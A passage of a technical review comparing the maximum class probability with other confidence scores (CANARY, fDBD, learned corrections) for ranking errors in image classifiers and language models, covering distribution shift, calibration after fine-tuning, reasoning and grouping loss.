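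One exception is Swin-B, another vision transformer, on which Trust Score had a lower average E-AURC than the MCP for every group of corruptions and both natural datasets. For weather effects such as snow and fog, its E-AURC was 0.058, compared with 0.070 for the MCP and 0.065 for CANARY. Across all five networks, Trust Score matched or beat the MCP in 130 of 385 settings on E-AURC but in only 17 on AUROC. It apparently kept more errors out of the top of the ranking but put more pairs in the wrong order overall.

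Shin and Kim give a geometric reason for using signals other than the MCP. ViT-B/16 represents each image with 768 features. Around any given image, the MCP changes fastest in one direction, and small steps in the 767 directions at right angles to it leave the MCP almost unchanged.

But the same is true of any smooth single-number score, including CANARY's and even η(x), the best possible one. Ignoring some directions would be a weakness only if they contained information about errors, and Shin and Kim accept that only experiments can settle this. The network's output may still contain any such information. With 1,000 classes and 768 features, the logits can in principle preserve every feature, so the loss would occur when the MCP reduces them to one number.

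### CANARY

CANARY adds a feature distance to the MCP without retraining the classifier. It has four steps:

1. Take the features of all training images that the network classifies correctly, find the 512 directions in which they vary most, and remove those directions. What is left of an image's features is its residual.
2. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest residual among the correct training images of the predicted class.
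3. Convert this distance and the MCP into percentiles among correctly classified validation images. A low percentile means an unusually large distance or an unusually low MCP.
4. Add the logarithms of the two percentiles, with a weight w on the MCP and 1 − w on the distance. The value of w is the one that gives the best AUROC on ordinary validation images.

Suppose two images both have an MCP at the 30th percentile, but the first has a distance at the 50th percentile and the second at the 2nd. With w = 0.8, the second image drops to the rank of an image with a typical distance and an MCP at the 13th percentile. With w = 0.95, it drops only to the rank of one with an MCP at the 25th. The fitted w was 0.95 for ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, 0.80 for Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, and 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4.

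Shin and Kim remove the main directions because these mostly separate the classes, which the MCP already reflects. Their tests suggest that this removal matters little, since the combined AUROC varied by at most 0.2 points whether they removed no directions or as many as nine tenths of them. Comparing distances within the predicted class improved AUROC by 5.6 points when the distance was the only score, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with the MCP. Using the predicted class mattered more on ImageNet-A, where distances to the whole training set made the ranking worse for ViT-B/16.

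CANARY matched or beat the MCP on E-AURC in 382 of 385 settings (five networks, each under 77 shifts) and on AUROC in 379. Its worst loss in AUROC was 0.02 points. SIRC, an older combination, adds a measure of the residual's overall size to the softmax score. It matched or beat the MCP on E-AURC in 289 settings, and its worst loss in AUROC was almost 4 points.

These counts are better evidence that CANARY is safe to use than that it helps much. A weight of 0.95 keeps the score close to the MCP, so large losses are unlikely. Of the 385 settings, 375 use corrupted copies of the ImageNet validation photographs, and w was fitted on the uncorrupted originals. The settings are therefore far from independent tests, although fitting a single number leaves little room for overfitting.

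The average gains are modest. CANARY reduced the share of misordered pairs from 16.8% to 15.9% for EfficientNet-B4, from 14.7% to 14.2% for ConvNeXt-B, and by less than 0.1 points for ViT-B/16. On CIFAR-100, it raised average AUROC by 0.4 points for one network and 0.1 points for another.

The gains shrink as the MCP gets better. To test whether architecture explains this, Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning. CANARY raised the average AUROC under shift by 0.08 points for the version whose MCP had an AUROC of 87.8% on ordinary photographs, and by 0.42 points for the version whose MCP had 86.5%. Architecture therefore can't be the only cause, but the comparison doesn't show that the MCP's quality is the cause, because fine-tuning also changes the features.

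Normalised logits also help most where the MCP is worst. The three networks that gain most from CANARY belong to the EfficientNet, Swin and ConvNeXt families, in which Xia and colleagues found label smoothing. Some of CANARY's gain may therefore come from correcting a distortion that could be corrected using the logits alone. For EfficientNet-B4, a temperature fitted for ranking cut NAURC by 41% on ordinary photographs, while CANARY cut E-AURC by 11% on shifted ones. These figures are not directly comparable, because the test images differ and the trained versions may too. Shin and Kim compared CANARY with 19 other scores, but not with normalised logits or a temperature fitted for ranking.

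CANARY also cannot detect an image whose features are typical of the wrong class, because its distance to that class's training examples is then small. Other feature scores can find some errors that it misses. One of them, fDBD, uses the distance from an image's features to the boundaries between classes. On ViT-B/16, Swin-B and ResNet-50, it was worse than the MCP on every group of corruptions but much better on ImageNet-R:

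| E-AURC on ImageNet-R, in thousandths | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 114.6 | 128.3 | 126.9 |
| CANARY | 113.5 | 102.4 | 121.4 |
| fDBD | 94.1 | 91.7 | 107.7 |

All three scores rank the same predictions, so at least 18%, 29% and 15% of the MCP's E-AURC on these renditions was ranking error. This fits the large grouping loss that Perez-Lebel and colleagues measured on ImageNet-R. But to use fDBD only where it helps, a system would have to detect that its inputs had changed from photographs to renditions.

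## Whether language models' answer probabilities show the same pattern

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and applies the softmax, so each step is a classification with very many classes. When the model answers a multiple-choice question by writing a letter, the MCP is the largest probability among the answer options at that step.

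Researchers compute a language model's maximum class probability (MCP) on multiple-choice questions either over the whole vocabulary or over the answer options alone. If a model gives A a probability of 0.60, the other three letters 0.30 together, and all remaining tokens 0.10, the MCP is 0.60 over the whole vocabulary and 0.67 over the four options. The two versions can rank questions differently because the probability outside the options varies from question to question.

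Free-form answers are harder to score because one answer can be worded in many ways. A model asked for the capital of Australia might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.40, "It is Canberra" 0.30, "The capital is Canberra" 0.20 and "Sydney" 0.10. The most likely text has a probability of only 0.40, although the three wordings that mean Canberra total 0.90. Longer texts also tend to get lower probabilities because the tokens' probabilities are multiplied, so ten tokens at 0.90 each give 0.35. A low maximum can therefore mean that the probability is split among several wordings of one answer or that no answer is likely.

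### Chat models of 2023 and 2024

In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) avoided this problem by using only multiple-choice questions. They tested 14 models fine-tuned for chat on five datasets: ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (completing everyday descriptions), MMLU (57 academic subjects), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and WinoGrande (ambiguous sentences). Each model answered about 21,000 questions in two phrasings, without writing out any reasoning. The MCP was the probability of the answer letter, computed over the whole vocabulary. The table gives averages for seven of the models, in percent.

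| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of the MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1 | 51.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3 | 69.4 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2 | 59.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3 | 75.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6 | 85.5 |

Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not reliably better calibrated (correlation −0.21, not statistically significant). But the more accurate models' probabilities were better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC. Plaut and colleagues conclude that ranking should improve as models become more capable, but that calibration will not necessarily improve.

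The ImageNet classifiers in Galil and colleagues' study showed no such link between accuracy and AUROC. Part of the difference comes from the weakest language models, which were close to guessing, so their probabilities could do little to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Among the ten most accurate language models, the correlation falls to about 0.66. SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo were equally accurate, but their AUROCs differ by 16 points.

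WinoGrande had the lowest average AUROC, 57.9%, compared with 66.6% to 71.9% for the other datasets. Plaut and colleagues found this puzzling because accuracy on WinoGrande, 59.3%, was not unusually low. But its questions have only two options, so 59.3% is much closer to chance than it would be with four.

The ranking was useful even with very few labels. Plaut and colleagues used 20 labelled questions to choose a threshold for each model, and let the model abstain below it. A correct answer earned one point and an error lost two. Abstaining raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score per hundred questions from 1.7 to 27.0, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2.

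### What fine-tuning does to the probabilities

Plaut and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to fine-tuning, because Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that a family of language models was well calibrated before fine-tuning. Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts the information about uncertainty but does not erase it. The comparison is indirect because they did not test their own 14 models before fine-tuning.

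A simplified calculation shows how calibration can suffer while the ranking survives. Suppose a pretrained model has exactly correct probabilities for two options, and η is the probability of the likelier one. Further training rewards right answers and subtracts a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for moving away from the pretrained probabilities. The best probability p for the likelier option then satisfies

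log[p / (1 − p)] = log[η / (1 − η)] + (2η − 1)/β

With β = 0.5, true probabilities of 0.70 and 0.90 become 0.84 and 0.98, so the model is overconfident but the order does not change. As β approaches zero, both values approach 1 and become hard to tell apart. With more than two options, the order can also change. This calculation is only an illustration, because real chat training rewards human approval as well as correctness.

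### Larger models and noisier questions

Rabanser and Papernot tested two sizes of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, in an appendix to their 2025 paper. Moving from 4 billion to 12 billion parameters raised accuracy from 56.2% to 68.9% on ARC-Challenge and from 59.6% to 74.5% on MMLU. E-AURC fell from 0.114 to 0.091 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.107 to 0.082 on MMLU. They take this as evidence that a larger model comes closer to a perfect ranking.

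The improvement disappears after a correction for accuracy, so the larger Gemma made fewer errors but did not rank them better. At accuracy a, a random ranking has an E-AURC of about −a log a, which also falls over this range. Dividing a model's E-AURC by this value gives its NAURC, which is 0.35 for both models on ARC-Challenge, and 0.35 for the smaller model and 0.37 for the larger one on MMLU.

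The same appendix splits MMLU by how much people and language models agreed on the answers. The smaller model's E-AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. Since −a log a never exceeds 0.368, the NAURC on the noisiest quarter was at least 0.86, so the ranking there was not much better than random. As with the image networks, temperature scaling lowered ECE but left E-AURC almost unchanged. Averaging five fine-tuned copies of the model improved both.

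### Models that return option probabilities

In 2026 several companies began to offer decision models, which take a text and a list of allowed answers and return a probability for each answer without writing anything. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them on 1,273 four-option questions from US medical examinations. It scored each answer by the probability of the selected option, normally the largest. The table gives results for six models. The last three columns use a threshold of 0.90.

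| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Correct answers above threshold (%) | Errors above threshold (%) | Error rate above threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 88.3 | 0.901 | 77 | 10 | 1.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 89.1 | 0.895 | 84 | 19 | 2.7 |
| Mercury Decide | 85.2 | 0.865 | 89 | 41 | 7.4 |
| Solar Decide | 82.6 | 0.811 | 86 | 50 | 10.8 |
| Kev 4B | 67.7 | 0.784 | 22 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Clef Flash | 73.7 | 0.766 | 47 | 14 | 9.7 |

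The probabilities of right and wrong answers still overlap. Of the 137 wrong answers from GPT-6 Luna Decisions, 26 had a probability of at least 0.90, as did half of Solar Decide's wrong answers. The best AUROCs are higher than GPT-4 Turbo's average on the older tests, but the questions differ. Across the 13 models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC is about 0.93, which supports Plaut and colleagues' prediction that the probabilities of more accurate models would better separate right answers from wrong ones.

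The models differed much more in calibration than in AUROC. Solar Decide's answers above the threshold had an average probability of 0.98, but only 89% of them were right. Kev 4B, the least accurate model, ranked its answers slightly worse than Solar Decide did but had a far lower error rate above 0.90, because it seldom gave such a high probability. Users therefore have to choose a separate threshold for each model.

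These results may not carry over to ordinary language models. TypeSafe, the company behind Jev, describes a special training method for calibrated decisions, and a service can adjust its probabilities before returning them.

A score that detects errors well on one task can also do worse on another. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev on 172 questions from Spanish medical examinations, in Spanish and English. Its AUROC was 0.90 in Spanish and 0.92 in English, and its ECE was at most 0.03. On 52 descriptions of difficult cases, each with 5 to 18 possible diagnoses, its AUROC fell to 0.74 and its ECE rose to 0.17. GPT-6 Luna's AUROC on the difficult cases was higher, at 0.88. The samples are small, and Jev made only 12 errors on the Spanish questions and 14 on the English ones.

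In another 18 cases, the list omitted the right diagnosis, so every answer was wrong. A threshold of 0.90 would still have accepted at least one of these answers for six of the nine model configurations tested. Probabilities over a list of options add up to one even when every option is wrong, so a high MCP may mean only that the other options are worse.

For some models, the MCP separates right answers from wrong ones much less well. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.736 in English and 0.648 in Arabic for Qwen, and 0.615 and 0.595 for Jais, a model built for Arabic. The English and Arabic questions were different, so language may not be the cause of the gap. Even among the fifth of English questions on which Jais was most confident, 43% of its answers were wrong. Using the margin between the two most likely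 options as the score greatly improved the ranking for some ImageNet networks, but here it ranked answers slightly worse than the MCP did in all four cases. These questions have only a few options, so there is no long tail of unlikely classes for the margin to exclude.

### Reasoning before the answer

The most accurate current models usually write out their reasoning first, and this changes what the MCP measures. Suppose that a model would conclude B in six out of ten attempts at a question and C in the other four. Once it has written an argument for B, it may give the letter B a probability of 0.99. The model's overall probability for B is an average over all the arguments it might have written:

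P(B | question) = Σᵣ P(r | question) × P(B | question, r)

Here r is a piece of reasoning. The sum is about 0.6 in this example, but a user who reads the letter's probability after a single piece of reasoning sees 0.99. One can estimate the sum by sampling several attempts and computing the fraction that give that letter.

Even this estimate can rank errors worse with reasoning than without it. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, a 2026 paper, used agreement between samples as the score. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, turning reasoning on lowered AUROC from 0.927 to 0.876 for a model with 32 billion parameters and from 0.902 to 0.838 for one with 8 billion. The title suggests this happens because a model that reasons tends to reach the same wrong answer repeatedly. Reasoning also changes which questions the model gets wrong, so the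 AUROCs with and without it cover different errors.

Confidence scores based on tokens are also poor at choosing between attempts at the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports an overall AUROC of 0.799 for a score based on the gap between logits. When a correct attempt was paired with a wrong one, the correct attempt scored higher in only 58.3% of pairs from the same question, compared with 80.1% of pairs from different questions. The score mostly separates easy questions from hard ones, and the overall AUROC is close to the 80.1% figure because 99% of all pairs came from different questions.

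There is less evidence on the MCP itself when models reason before answering. *STEP* (2026) uses it as a baseline on four multiple-choice datasets, but only for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, both from 2024. Freyer and colleagues also tested 15 configurations of generative models, most of which reasoned first. The best answered 96.9% of the questions correctly, but the study has no option probabilities for any of these configurations.

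Providers often do not offer these probabilities. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message saying that reasoning models do not support them. A user in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, obtained them from both models with reasoning switched off. On Google's forum, a user reports in *Get logprobs at output token level* that Google's interface did not return them for Gemini 2.0 Flash. All of these models are now old, and OpenAI's decision interface returns option probabilities for GPT-6 Luna.

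One substitute is to ask the model to write down a probability. GPT-6 Sol's written probabilities had an AUROC of 0.87 on Madrid-García and colleagues' difficult cases, about the same as the option probabilities from GPT-6 Luna. Two small models run locally did much worse, at 0.57 and 0.62. Researchers with access to a model's internal features can instead train a small classifier on them, much as ConfidNet does for images. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports an AUROC above 0.9 for such a classifier on competition mathematics, using a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

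### Different accuracy at the same confidence

Language models also show grouping loss, the loss from giving one score to answers with different chances of being right. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked several versions of LLaMA, Mistral and Mixtral for people's birth years, the founders of businesses and the composers of songs. They measured confidence using either a probability the model wrote or the agreement between several of its answers. Neither score is the MCP, so the study tests for grouping loss in general, not in the MCP itself.

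They formed some subgroups by hand, using the person's popularity, nationality or gender. They found others by applying Perez-Lebel and colleagues' decision-tree method to the model's internal representation of each question. With agreement as the score, Mistral 7B looked well calibrated on birth years overall. It was reasonably calibrated for American and French people but very poorly for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

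The estimated grouping loss measures how much accuracy varied at equal confidence. Chen and colleagues use a form of the Brier score that counts each squared error twice, so half the reported loss is the variance of the subgroups' accuracy around the average at the same confidence. On composers, the reported loss for Mistral 7B's written probabilities was 0.0955, so subgroup accuracy typically differed from that average by 22 percentage points (the square root of half the loss). With agreement as the score, the difference was 15 points for LLaMA 7B and 7 for Mistral 7B. For Mistral 7B on birth years it was only 3 points, despite the contrast between nationalities, some of which the decision tree may have missed.

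Ordinary calibration with isotonic regression nearly eliminated the calibration loss of Mistral's written probabilities on composers, from 0.947 to below 0.001, but lowered the grouping loss only from 0.0955 to 0.0913. Fitting a separate regression in each of the tree's eight subgroups cut the grouping loss to 0.0089. This second method had no advantage on open-ended questions, where the subgroups are harder to identify.

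### Learning a correction to the MCP

Tran, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Answer*, tried to correct the MCP directly in models that answer questions about video and sound. These models choose from a fixed list of answers, so the MCP works as it does for an image classifier. The new score is

α(x) × MCP + (1 − α(x)) × r(x)

where r(x) is a second estimate of the chance that the answer is right, and α(x) is the weight on the MCP for that input. Two small networks compute r and α from the model's logits and internal features. They learn from right-or-wrong labels on validation data while the original model stays frozen, so the answers do not change. In the table, all values are percentages, with the MCP's first and the new score's second. The datasets contain questions about musical performances.

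| Model and dataset | AURC | AURC of a perfect ranking | ECE | Coverage at 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-TIGER, MUSIC-AVQA | 8.67 → 8.41 | 2.80 | 8.83 → 4.88 | 14.3 → 17.2 |
| ST-AVQA, MUSIC-AVQA | 16.05 → 15.46 | 4.90 | 6.23 → 1.35 | 1.7 → 3.7 |
| TSPM, MUSIC-AVQA | 10.40 → 9.76 | 3.11 | 4.63 → 1.51 | 8.8 → 8.9 |
| QA-TIGER, MUSIC-AVQA-v2.0 (balanced) | 9.84 → 9.23 | 3.16 | 13.79 → 3.52 | 2.4 → 10.6 |

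The correction cut ECE by 45% to 78% but closed only 4% to 9% of the AURC gap between the MCP and a perfect ranking. The jump in coverage in the last row is less reliable than the change in AURC, because a few very confident errors can determine coverage at such a low risk.

Tran and colleagues prove that the MCP gives the optimal ranking if it equals the true chance of a correct answer for every input. This result is a special case of Chow's rule. Ordinary calibration does not guarantee this equality, which is stricter than necessary because only the order of the scores has to be right.

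The argument for the correction relies on the inference that a score with a smaller mean squared error must also rank better, but this does not follow. Suppose half of the answers have a 0.9 chance of being right and the other half 0.7. Scores of 0.79 for the first half and 0.81 for the second are each off by only 0.11, yet they put the halves in the wrong order. Scores of 0.5 and 0.3 are each off by 0.4 but put them in the right order. The evidence that the correction improves ranking therefore comes only from the experiments.

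Three other methods, dropout averaging, vector scaling and the sum of squared probabilities, had nearly the same AURC as the MCP. Tran and colleagues left out temperature scaling because they mistakenly believed that it cannot change the ranking. For QA-TIGER on MUSIC-AVQA, the correction gave an AURC of 8.41% when it used both the logits and the combined features for video, sound and question. Using only the logits gave 8.96%, and using only the combined features gave 8.75%, both worse than the uncorrected MCP.
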